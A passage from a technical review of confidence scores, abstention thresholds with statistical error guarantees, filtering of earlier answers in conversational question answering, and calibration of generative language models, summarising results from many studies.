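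The full-text calibrator's poor result is harder to reconcile with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found. A likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues kept the model's probabilities as inputs and trained small decision trees on fixed vectors, while Varshney and colleagues trained a whole BERT model to judge correctness from the text. But Zhang and colleagues also tested a calibrator that used only a vector from a general BERT model, and it still predicted correctness better than MaxProb. Their training data came from two datasets on which the model's accuracy differed, which would have made correctness easier to predict.

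In *Uncertainty-aware Language Modeling for Selective Question Answering*, Yang, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023) found that a BERT model's accuracy fell to 49% on the 5% of answers with the highest probability, and to 0% on those with the very highest. When they instead ranked answers by a dropout score, based on variation between runs, accuracy on the top 5% was 93%. These results conflict with those of Kamath and colleagues, who found variance much worse than MaxProb, and Varshney and colleagues, who found that accuracy usually rises with MaxProb.

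Part of the collapse may be due to the test, which included only answerable questions. The model had learned from SQuAD 2.0 to reply "no answer", and every confident "no answer" would count as wrong. The work also comes from a company, Themis AI, and demonstrates the company's own software. The result is weak evidence for using variance until someone repeats it.

For a new system, MaxProb is therefore a sensible starting point. The dropout mean is worth testing if the extra runs are practical, and a calibrator is most likely to help when the system's accuracy varies across the kinds of question users ask. Researchers have also recently tried to correct MaxProb instead of replacing it. Tran and colleagues freeze the main model and train two small additions, one to estimate whether the answer is correct and one to set MaxProb's weight for each input. The combined score beat both MaxProb and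 dropout on three video datasets, but nobody has shown that it would do the same for text spans.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The coverage figures so far use thresholds chosen after the test answers were marked. A real system needs its threshold before the questions arrive. The obvious method is to take some labelled questions, called the calibration set, and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 15% of the accepted answers are wrong.

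A threshold can meet a 15% error limit by luck. If the true error rate among the answers it accepts is 18%, a sample of 100 of them will still contain 15 or fewer errors about one time in four. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the highest coverage among those that pass makes a lucky pass more likely.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, add a safety margin based on the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical method from 1934. With the list of thresholds fixed in advance, the procedure is:

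1. Start with a strict threshold and count the accepted answers in the calibration set, m, and the wrong ones among them, k.
2. Find the highest error rate R at which k or fewer errors would still occur at least 5% of the time.
3. If R is no higher than the target, move to the next, looser threshold and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

In symbols, R is the largest value for which

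P(Binomial(m, R) ≤ k) ≥ 0.05

For example, 10 errors among 100 accepted answers give an R of about 16%, so the threshold fails a target of 15%. With 100 errors among 1,000 answers, R is about 12%, so the threshold passes.

Testing in a fixed order limits the risk that comes from trying many thresholds. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if it passes the first such threshold on the list. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds come later.

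The first threshold can pass only if it accepts enough answers. Even with no errors, it needs 19 answers for a target of 15%, 59 for a target of 5% and 299 for a target of 1%. A single bad result near the start can also end the search too early. *I-CALM* (2026) therefore starts from several points on the list and divides the 5% chance of failure among them. With five starting points, each gets 1%, which raises the minimum for a 15% target from 19 answers to 29.

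A looser guarantee allows more answers. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, choose the loosest threshold for which

wrong accepted answers + 1 ≤ target × accepted answers

This method builds on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use labelled examples to provide guarantees about a model's outputs. The table shows how many errors each rule allows when the target is 15%.

| Accepted answers in the calibration set | No safety margin | LEC | Clopper–Pearson |
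|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| 500 | 75 | 74 | 61 |

COIN is designed to find a threshold whose true error rate is below the target for at least 95% of possible calibration sets. LEC limits the chance of error only on average, over all calibration sets and new questions, so the threshold from any particular set may be too loose. With hundreds of accepted answers, LEC's rule adds almost no safety margin. LEC suits a developer who sets many thresholds and cares about the average, but COIN's stricter bound is better for one who will rely on a single threshold.

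Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, compared the rules on conversational questions from CoQA and medical multiple-choice questions, using two generative models and a target error rate of 15%. With no safety margin, the error rate on new questions exceeded the target in 61% to 72% of random splits of the data. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, it exceeded the target in only 1% to 3% of splits. For one model on CoQA, the bound also lowered the share of correct answers that were shown from 68% to 45%.

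LEC exceeded the target in 18% to 27% of splits, which is surprisingly different from the result with no margin, given that the two rules differ by only one permitted error. As printed, the new rule that Lin and Dong propose could never accept an answer at this target, because it requires a running total below about −0.85 after the first answer, when the lowest possible total at that point is −0.15. Their figures are therefore best treated as a rough guide to the trade-off.

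Sometimes no threshold meets the target, because even the model's most confident answers contain too many errors. LEC then withholds every answer. It can also pass a withheld question to a second model and choose both models' thresholds together, so that the guarantee covers the answers from the whole system.

### What the guarantee assumes

COIN assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from one population, while LEC assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the questions is equally likely. Consecutive questions from one conversation may break either assumption, because they share a topic and a passage.

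The guarantee also no longer holds if the developer changes how the system computes its scores, and it covers only what the chosen marking rule counts as an error.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee is an average over the population and may not hold for each group within it. This matters for mixtures like those of Kamath and colleagues, where answers to unfamiliar questions were much less accurate than average. A developer who can tell the two groups apart can set a threshold for each, but each threshold needs its own labelled questions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection, notes that separate thresholds give a guarantee for each subset, but that the guarantee becomes uninformative when a subset is small.

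### When the questions change

If the mix of questions changes, the developer can sometimes correct for it by giving some calibration questions more weight. Each question's weight is its frequency among new questions divided by its frequency in the calibration set. Suppose a threshold accepts 100 calibration answers:

| Kind of question | Accepted answers | Wrong | Share of new accepted answers | Weight |
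|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 4 | 50% | 0.625 |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 8 | 50% | 2.5 |

The unweighted error rate is 12/100 = 12%. With the weights, it is (4 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5)/100 = 22.5%, so a threshold that met a 15% target before the change would now miss it.

This correction assumes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of a correct answer for any given input does not. The result also depends heavily on the 20 unfamiliar answers. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger calibration sets, that capping them generally introduces bias, and that estimating them from data requires further control of the errors. If users ask a kind of question missing from the calibration set, weighting cannot correct for it.

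Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, tested the problem on extractive datasets with two large language models, Llama-3-8B and the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They calibrated the system on SQuAD questions, evaluated it on 4,212 NewsQA questions about news articles, and counted an answer as correct if its F1 was at least 0.5. The system had to answer at least 60% of the questions with no more than 10% errors.

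A simple method that treated the estimated error rate as exact found an apparently suitable threshold for Llama in 99.9% of repeated trials. The actual error rate on NewsQA was 27.8%, almost three times the limit. For DeepSeek, the same method found a threshold in only one trial, with an actual error rate of 21.9%.

Liu and colleagues' method includes a safety margin for the estimated weights, and it accepted no threshold in any of the 2,000 trials. Marking the NewsQA answers afterwards showed that this was the correct result. At a 10% error rate, Llama could have answered about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%, both far below the required 60%.

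However, the refusals alone are weak evidence that the method can detect an impossible target, because it refuses very often. It approved a threshold in only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, while a version given the exact weights did so in 583. Liu and colleagues also prove that if a developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, sometimes a suitable threshold exists but no valid method can confirm it, however much data is available.

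Labels from current users avoid the need for weights. Suppose a system has been using a fixed threshold, and people check a random sample of 200 answers that it recently showed. If 20 are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is about 14%, which supports a claim of less than 15% errors for that period. People should also check some withheld answers to estimate how many correct ones the threshold removed.

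## Filtering a model's earlier answers in a conversation

In a conversation, one mistake can lead to others because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. A system can reduce this risk by removing doubtful answers from that input. The user has still seen those answers, though, and may ask about them. If the system removes a correct answer, the model may be unable to identify what the next question refers to.

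### How errors spread between turns

Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, give an example of one wrong answer causing another. In a children's story from CoQA, a girl "was thinking of turning back" while her dog "was acting very interested". The model wrongly answered "little" to one question, and the correct answer to the next was "He was interested". When the history contained the true previous answer, the model answered "was acting very interested". When it contained "little" instead, the model answered "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl. Across CoQA's development questions, replacing the true earlier answers with the model's own lowered F1 from 76.0 to 71.6.

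The loss was larger on QuAC. Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci (2021), in *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering*, tested a version of BERT that marks which words in the passage belonged to earlier answers. Its F1 fell from 63.4 with the true earlier answers to 53.5 with its own, slightly below the 54.8 of a BERT model that ignored the conversation.

Only part of this loss comes from spreading errors. The correct earlier answers also show the model which parts of the passage to avoid, because two answers in a QuAC conversation rarely overlap. When Siblini and colleagues marked the correct answer to the current question as if it were an earlier answer, F1 fell from 63.4 to 41.7.

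The recorded questions cause another distortion. The human student wrote each QuAC question after reading the true answer to the previous one, whereas a real user would be responding to the model's answer. If the model answers differently, the next recorded question may not make sense. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, checked 100 conversations and found that 23% of the questions became invalid in this way. Most often, a pronoun or phrase no longer referred to anything. In 37% of those cases, the model's previous answer was correct but different from the recorded one.

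Large language models also make more mistakes after a mistake. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, five models were wrong in 35% to 44% of turns that followed a wrong answer, compared with 6% to 22% of turns that followed a correct one. Difficult conversations may explain some of this difference, since they produce several wrong answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives stronger evidence because it deliberately inserted errors into the history. More inserted errors lowered later accuracy, even in large models, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

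### How AS-ConvQA filters the history

Jeong and colleagues call their system AS-ConvQA, and tested it with BERT and RoBERTa. It works as follows:

1. Train the model for one pass through the data with true answers in the history.
2. Have the model answer every training question, and compute a confidence or an uncertainty for each answer.
3. Train the model for a second pass with its own answers in the history. Include each answer with a probability equal to its confidence, or to 1 minus its uncertainty.
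4. In use, keep an earlier answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, or its uncertainty below one. The earlier question stays in the history either way.

In step 3, for example, an answer with an uncertainty of 0.3 stays in the history 70% of the time. The random choice trains the model on histories with missing answers, which it will also encounter in use. This training seems to matter, as a model trained only with true answers did worse than the others when its history contained its own answers or no answers.

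The confidence score is MaxProb, and the uncertainty score is normalised entropy from ten dropout runs, although F1 was already stable with about five runs. Both formulas apply to a single boundary of the span, and the paper does not explain how to combine the start and end scores.

Jeong and colleagues searched for a temperature between 0 and 2 that gave a low ECE or UCE, and for a threshold within 0.25 of the median score. A threshold at the median would remove half of the answers.

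### Results on QuAC and CoQA

The table shows F1 scores for different conversation histories. CoQA's answers are not always spans, so Jeong and colleagues instead used the supporting text that the human answerer highlighted, and added the words "yes" and "no" to the end of each passage.

| Earlier answers in the history | QuAC, BERT | QuAC, RoBERTa | CoQA, BERT | CoQA, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
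| None | 55.44 | 61.24 | 70.83 | 75.56 |
| All predicted answers | 55.76 | 61.53 | 71.28 | 75.42 |
| Filtered by confidence | 57.03 | 62.47 | 72.00 | 76.52 |
| Filtered by uncertainty | 57.35 | 62.33 | 72.08 | 76.33 |
| Filtered by the average of both | 57.06 | 62.18 | 71.99 | 76.76 |
| True answers | 59.86 | 65.08 | 72.79 | 77.62 |

Including all the predicted answers was hardly better than including none, which suggests that the correct answers helped about as much as the wrong ones hurt. Filtering did better than either in every column.

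For BERT on QuAC, filtering the model's earlier answers by uncertainty scored 1.59 points higher than keeping them all. Using the true answers instead scored 4.10 points higher, so filtering closed about 39% of the gap. It closed 23% for RoBERTa on QuAC, and on CoQA it closed 53% for BERT and 41% for RoBERTa. Removing every wrong answer would probably still not close the whole gap, because true answers also keep the recorded questions valid and show the model which spans to avoid.

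Averaging confidence and uncertainty brought little further benefit. Jeong and colleagues compared the better-scoring half of the questions from each filter's model and found an overlap of about 75% on QuAC and 77% on CoQA, whereas unrelated scores would overlap by about 50%. The two filters therefore make many of the same decisions, and confidence needs only one run per question instead of the ten needed for uncertainty.

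The differences between the filters are small, and some may be due to chance, because the paper does not report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. The results come from the development sets, because the test sets are not public. Jeong and colleagues do not say whether they chose the threshold on separate questions. If they chose it on the evaluation questions, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

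### Why scaling the uncertainty may have helped

On QuAC, the confidence was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 2.16 points, and temperature scaling raised this to 3.31. The uncertainty looked far worse calibrated before scaling, with a UCE of 18.16 points, but scaling reduced this to 4.90.

The two scores are surprisingly different for such similar models. Part of the difference may come from the flaw in UCE described earlier, since normalised entropy can differ from the error rate even when every probability is correct. This is an inference that the paper does not test. Some of the error may also be real, because averaging over dropout runs changes the probabilities.

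If UCE is a poor guide, the question is why filtering by the scaled uncertainty gave a higher F1. Jeong and colleagues suggest that scaling exposed the model to a wider range of uncertainties in training. This could help whether or not the entropy matches the error rate, as an invented example shows:

| | Uncertainty | Chance of being in the history during training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer, before scaling | 0.05 | 95% |
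| Doubtful answer, before scaling | 0.12 | 88% |
| Safe answer, after scaling | 0.20 | 80% |
| Doubtful answer, after scaling | 0.60 | 40% |

In use, a threshold between the two answers' confidence scores always removes the less confident answer. Before scaling, the model has had little training with that answer removed. Scaling makes the training conditions closer to those in use.

Temperature scaling spreads out the uncertainty values, but it can also change which answers rank as most uncertain. A developer could separate the two effects by replacing each uncertainty with its rank, rescaled from 0 to 1, and retraining. This spreads out the values but keeps their order. If it raised F1 as much as temperature scaling did, the wider spread would be enough to explain the gain.

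### When the filter removes a correct answer

Jeong and colleagues describe a failure in a conversation about the pop group Girls Aloud. The passage mentions official calendars, an autobiography and a deal to endorse a brand of hair products. Asked "What else did they do/create?", the model correctly answered that the group had co-written the autobiography. The answer's uncertainty was above the threshold, so the filter removed it. When next asked "What else did they do?", the model gave the autobiography again. A model that kept all its earlier answers replied with the hair-product deal.

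The two questions are almost the same, and without the first answer the input did not show that the autobiography had already come up. In an experiment by Siblini and colleagues, the model became much less likely to choose marked words as answers, which suggests how including the first answer would have prevented the repeat.

Jeong and colleagues blame badly estimated uncertainty. But the passage lists several things the group did, so the high entropy may reflect several valid answers. Matching entropy to the average error rate would not necessarily fix this. "What else" questions are especially hard for a filter because their answers tend to look uncertain, and the next question often depends on those answers.

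One remedy would be to keep a list of spans the model has already given and exclude them when a question asks for something else. Siblini and colleagues tested a less selective rule that excluded the words of all true earlier answers, which raised the F1 of BERT without conversation history from 54.8 to 56.9. The rule is riskier with a model's own answers, since a wrong answer to one question may be the right answer to a later one.

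In another conversation, keeping an earlier answer helped. The band Hanson had marked an anniversary by re-recording an album, and the next question was "Was it well received?". AS-ConvQA kept its correct answer about the album and replied that hundreds of fans had flown in for the event. A model with no earlier answers in its history found no answer, probably because it could not resolve the pronoun "it".

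The paper's example of a useful removal is harder to interpret. The first question was what made "this" so successful, where "this" meant the film *Laputa: Castle in the Sky*. The model that kept all its earlier answers replied with a composer's big break, then named *Laputa* when asked what else the studio had made. AS-ConvQA wrongly replied that the passage had no answer, removed that reply from the history, and then correctly named two later films. Because the two models had made different mistakes on the first question, the example does not show that the removal led to the correct answer.

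### What the study does not measure

The study does not report how many correct answers the filter removed. Answers on the worse side of the median had a much lower F1 than the others, so the scores can rank answers. But a filter that removes about half of all answers may still remove many correct ones.

*ConsistencyGate* (2026), which filters the facts that a language-model agent stores in memory, defines two measures that would fill this gap. Admission precision is the share of stored items that are correct, and admission recall is the share of correct items that are stored. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and the filter keeps 50, of which 42 are correct. Precision is 42/50 = 84%. Recall is 42/60 = 70%, so the filter has removed 30% of the correct answers.

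People would have to mark the answers, because F1 is a poor guide to correctness on QuAC. *Ditch the Gold Standard* reports that people judged 82.6% of BERT's answers correct in live conversations, while the model's F1 on the recorded questions was 63.2. The questions were different, but much of the gap comes from open questions with valid answers that are missing from the references.

The study also does not compare its filter with one that removes the same number of answers at random during both training and use. Training on incomplete histories might improve the model by itself. Jeong and colleagues report gains on both early and late questions, with larger gains on the late ones. The first question in a conversation has no earlier answers to filter, so any gain there must come from training or chance.

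### Filtering in newer systems

Recent studies have looked at the same problem in generative models, which also take their own earlier replies as input. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance fell by 30% to 40% on average when users revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same kind of task to test the effect of removing all the model's earlier replies. They replayed finished conversations, replacing each of those replies with "Acknowledged". The table covers the 1,924 conversations whose final reply was either right or wrong.

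| Original result | Conversations | Changed after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 303 became right (50.9%) |
| Right | 1,329 | 195 became wrong (14.7%) |

Removing the models' earlier replies raised overall accuracy from 69% to 75%, but nearly two conversations got worse for every three that improved. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. Removing the replies also helped models call software functions but made them worse at writing code.

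In a separate test on 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time. On average, 32% of the replacements improved the result, 11% made it worse and the rest changed nothing. How recent the reply was barely predicted its effect.

Uncertainty can help decide when to clear the conversation history. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) measures the average entropy of the words in each reply. If this average rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next, the system rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt and starts again without the earlier replies. Resets depend on the change in entropy, so a model that is always rather uncertain does not trigger them constantly.

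With a small Llama model, these resets beat random and regularly spaced ones on three tasks. On database questions, ERGO gained 40 percentage points over no resets and regular resets gained 26, but ERGO also reset the conversation more than twice as often (96 times against 44). The result on function calls is more informative, because ERGO reset less often than either alternative and still gained more (12.5 points, against 4.5 and 8.5). Each task had only 50 questions. Khalid and colleagues also warn that rewriting can lose details the model needs.

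A filter can also remove earlier replies when the next question doesn't need them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that 36% of users' later messages in real chat logs made sense on their own. They trained a small classifier to decide, for each new message, whether the model should see its earlier replies. The classifier uses features such as conversation length and message content, but no estimate of whether the replies were correct. The system kept over 99% of the performance of the full history with 87% of the text, so it saved computation without improving the replies.

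A system could combine the two approaches by removing an answer only if it is doubtful and the next question does not seem to depend on it. This rule might have kept the Girls Aloud answer, but none of these studies tests it on models that pick spans.

A developer could also use different thresholds for different kinds of answer, as with familiar and unfamiliar questions. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) argues that this can work better than a single threshold for an agent's memory. In a conversation, the threshold could be more lenient for questions that ask for one of several things. Strict filtering can still give better results in the long run. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent that stored only carefully selected results did worse at first than one with an error-free memory, but overtook it after about 2,000 tasks.

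A threshold may also need to change during a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked several confidence scores for Qwen2.5-7B before and after one further message from the user. The ECE of the model's stated confidence fell, while the ECE of a score based on the probability of the answer's words rose. Developers should therefore measure calibration separately for early and late turns.

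A mistake can also be left in the history and corrected with a note. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid. With the mistake left in the history, agents got 66% of the remaining entries right when a note gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the grid still contained the error.

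A user who has read a wrong answer is in a somewhat similar position, since deleting the answer from the model's input does not make the user forget it. But the helpful note contained the correct value, which a confidence filter does not have. A developer could test whether it would help to keep doubtful answers but label them as doubtful, by comparing labelled answers with deleted ones on the same conversations.

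## Applying the same checks to models that write their answers

A span-picking model chooses from a fixed list, so the probabilities of its possible answers sum to one. A generative model writes its answer one token at a time and could produce any text. It can word the same correct answer in many ways, each with its own probability, and recent models often write out their reasoning first. Companies may also hide the token probabilities from users. A developer can still mark the answers and compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, but needs another way to measure the model's confidence in each answer.

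### Early work with candidate lists

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested generative models but kept a closed list of answers. Their questions came with either multiple-choice options or a passage. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities:

P(answer | question) = Π P(token i | question, earlier tokens)

They divided each candidate's probability by the total for all the candidates. For questions with a passage, they took the ten most probable first tokens that appeared in the passage, scored the spans starting with those tokens and kept the best five.

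Their main model was UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 trained on many question-answering datasets. It had an ECE of 0.095 on one group of multiple-choice datasets and 0.222 on a harder group. A combination of methods, including temperature scaling, reduced the first figure to 0.044. On extractive datasets, the best method only reduced ECE from 0.114 to 0.103. These figures are not comparable with the ECEs given earlier for span models because they cover every candidate, not only the top answer, and a wrong candidate with a confidence near 0 adds almost nothing to the error.

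The wording of an answer had a large effect on its probability. One question asked for a description of a man who had practised for months for his driving test. The correct option, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04, but replacing it with "dedicated" raised the probability to 0.94. Jiang and colleagues therefore paraphrased each option by translating it into German and back, and added up the probabilities. This reduced ECE from 0.057 to 0.051 on multiple-choice questions but made no difference on extractive ones. They left out free-form answers because they had no good way to grade paraphrases, which language-model judges have since made easier.

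### Token probabilities

Without a candidate list, the simplest score uses the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The developer has to decide which tokens to include and how to combine them. In an invented example, a response has nine reasoning tokens and one answer token. One reasoning token has a probability of 0.20, and all the other tokens have 0.99.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of all ten probabilities | 0.18 |
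| Geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) | 0.84 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.91 |
| Answer token alone | 0.99 |

The product of the token probabilities penalises long responses. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each give only 0.00004. The two means avoid this, though the geometric mean is more sensitive to a single unlikely token. The answer token has a high probability because it follows from the reasoning, even if the reasoning contains a mistake.

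Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared these scores on three sets of mathematical word problems, using five models whose weights are public. The ordinary mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the mean over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows ECE for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. (The last two scores come up again below.)

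| Score | GSM8K (82% right) | GSMHard (35% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole response | 0.053 | 0.457 |
| Geometric mean over the whole response | 0.117 | 0.320 |
| Mean over the answer tokens | 0.166 | 0.622 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.097 | 0.333 |
| Dropout | 0.149 | 0.152 |

The first score's good result on GSM8K may be partly luck. The published figures suggest that its average confidence was about 0.8 on both datasets, which is close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K. But the score does contain some information about whether a response is correct. Ma and colleagues found that average token probabilities tended to rise during correct responses and fall during wrong ones.

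### How training for conversation affects the probabilities

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared both versions of six models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Presenting the question in a chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE.

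*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that many instruction-trained models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it was correct. Among models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out, but OpenAI's gpt-oss did not. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the variation between models, but the companies have not published enough detail to test this.

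They also argue, correctly, that recalibration cannot help once the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. But scores near 1 can still contain useful differences, as Mariya (2026) shows in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*. Mariya read the probabilities that two models gave to the option letters of medical examination questions, without letting them write any reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B had a confidence above 0.99 on 68.9% of the 2,816 English questions, and only 65.6% of those answers were right.

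Mariya then fitted a temperature on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The table shows the average results.

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 8.7 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 10.9 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 3.4 | 0.600 |
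| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 5.7 | 0.579 |

A temperature as high as 8.7 makes small differences between high probabilities visible. With two options, it turns 0.99 into 0.63 and 0.9999 into 0.74. Qwen's ranking was good enough to be useful, since answering only the 20% of English questions with the largest gap between the top two options reduced the error rate from 43.9% to 9.8%.

Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, also had a low ECE after scaling, but its scores gave little information about individual answers. In Arabic, 98% of its scaled confidences fell in two bins centred near 0.27 and 0.35, close to its overall accuracy, much like the constant scores described earlier. The English and Arabic questions came from different examinations, so the table doesn't show the effect of language.

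### Asking the model about its answer

Another approach is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compute

P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

If a model is asked whether its answer is correct and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", the confidence score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Getting this score normally requires processing the question and the whole response again. Ma and colleagues instead added the question about correctness to the end of the original response, which reduced the extra processing by 88%. Expected calibration error (ECE) was the same or better in 10 of 15 cases.

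Müller and colleagues found no meaningful relation between P(True) and correctness, which seems to conflict with some of the low ECEs that Ma and colleagues report. The apparent conflict arises partly because ECE can be low when a model is nearly always right. Qwen3-4B answered 93.8% of GSM8K questions correctly, and its P(True) had an ECE of 0.062, the same as a constant confidence of 1 would have had.

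A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage, which works even when the developer cannot see any probabilities. To test whether it matters who appears to have given the answer, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each MMLU option either in the model's own previous reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that option. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence and the ECE were, averaged over six models, when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

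| Method | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 26.1 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence 7.6 to 22.2 points higher. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as if the user had suggested it.

The MMLU test probably overstates the benefit. It included all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would help. The effect was smaller but still present on questions without options. For mathematical problems, ECE was 8.0 to 14.2 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Even with the answer in the user's message, the model's confidences in the four MMLU options, which should add up to 100%, added up to between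 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model reasons, its confidence should estimate how often it would solve the problem, while afterwards it should estimate how likely the particular answer it reached is to be correct. Finlay and colleagues trained models to give a separate confidence for each.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right 12 times. The target for the first confidence is 12/16 = 0.75 on every attempt. The target for the second is 1 on the 12 correct attempts and 0 on the other four. Training rewards each confidence by

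reward = 1 − (confidence − target)²

The training must also reward correct answers, because otherwise the model could earn nearly as much by giving wrong answers with low confidence. On one set of mathematical problems, this training gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE 52.5% lower than that of the best method with a single confidence. A system could use the first confidence to decide whether a question is worth a long response, and the second to decide whether to show the answer.

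### Agreement between sampled answers

Agreement between repeated answers, which appeared earlier as a score for ambiguous questions, does not depend on token probabilities. The steps are:

1. Sample several responses with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Use the share of responses in the chosen answer's group as its confidence.

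Suppose ten responses to the precipitation question give "gravity" seven times, "the force of gravity" twice and "wind" once. Grouping the first two answers raises the confidence in "gravity" from 0.7 to 0.9. This is the same correction as merging equivalent spans, except that the developer needs a rule or a second model to decide which answers match.

Müller and colleagues ran the largest test of this method. They collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from seven datasets, with ten samples for each prompt, and applied four confidence scores to all of them. Only agreement was well calibrated across models and datasets. P(True) and stated confidence stayed near the top of the scale. The fourth score, which multiplies adjusted token probabilities over the whole response, fell towards 0 whether the answer was right or wrong.

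They summarized calibration with the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. That correlation would not reveal confidence that was always too high by the same amount, but their calibration plots also showed confidence close to accuracy.

Agreement between responses can mislead as a measure of confidence in three ways, as Müller and colleagues note. The model may make the same mistake every time, which gives a wrong answer high confidence. A question may have several interpretations, or several correct answers as in the headache-drug example, which splits the responses. The responses may also be grouped incorrectly. Grouping was easy in their test because the answers were numbers or judgements about multiple-choice options, but it is harder for sentences. Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

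### Dropout on large language models

Monte Carlo dropout would take a lot of computation if the model had to write a long response again for every run, so Ma and colleagues generated one response with dropout off, kept its text fixed and ran the model over it several times with dropout on. At each answer token, they measured the mutual information between the runs. The confidence is 1 minus the mutual information, with negative values set to 0, averaged over the answer tokens. The entropy of the averaged predictions levelled off after about five runs.

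The method depends heavily on the dropout rate. The table shows the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 labelled questions from each dataset.

| Dropout rate | GSM8K | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.159 | 0.308 |
| 0.15 | 0.510 | 0.143 |
| 0.20 | 0.576 | 0.141 |

A dropout rate of 0.20 is the best of the three for GSMHard and the worst for GSM8K, so Ma and colleagues chose a rate for each combination of model and dataset. With these rates, dropout had the lowest raw ECE of all the scores on GSMHard for all five models, but on the other two datasets it had the lowest in only one of ten cases.

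For four of the five models, GSMHard needed a higher rate than the other datasets. Ma and colleagues suggest that harder questions need stronger disturbance to reveal uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that a higher rate makes the runs disagree more, which lowers the confidence in every answer. The best rate would then be the one that lowers average confidence to the model's accuracy, which is lower on hard questions. AUROC could help decide between these explanations because it depends only on how the answers are ranked, and lowering all the scores by a similar amount would barely change that ranking.

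Choosing the dropout rate also uses labelled answers, so a fair comparison would use labelled answers to adjust the other scores too. Isotonic regression on labelled questions reduced the ECE of Llama's answer-token score on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, compared with 0.152 for dropout. The regression used more labels than the search for a dropout rate, but it needs no extra runs. Dropout also cannot detect that the model might have reasoned differently, because the text stays fixed.

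### How well frontier models decline to answer

A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, instead adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The overall score runs from −100 to 100. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and come without passages, so they test what the model remembers. Under this scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is the earlier rule for when to answer with a threshold of 0.5.

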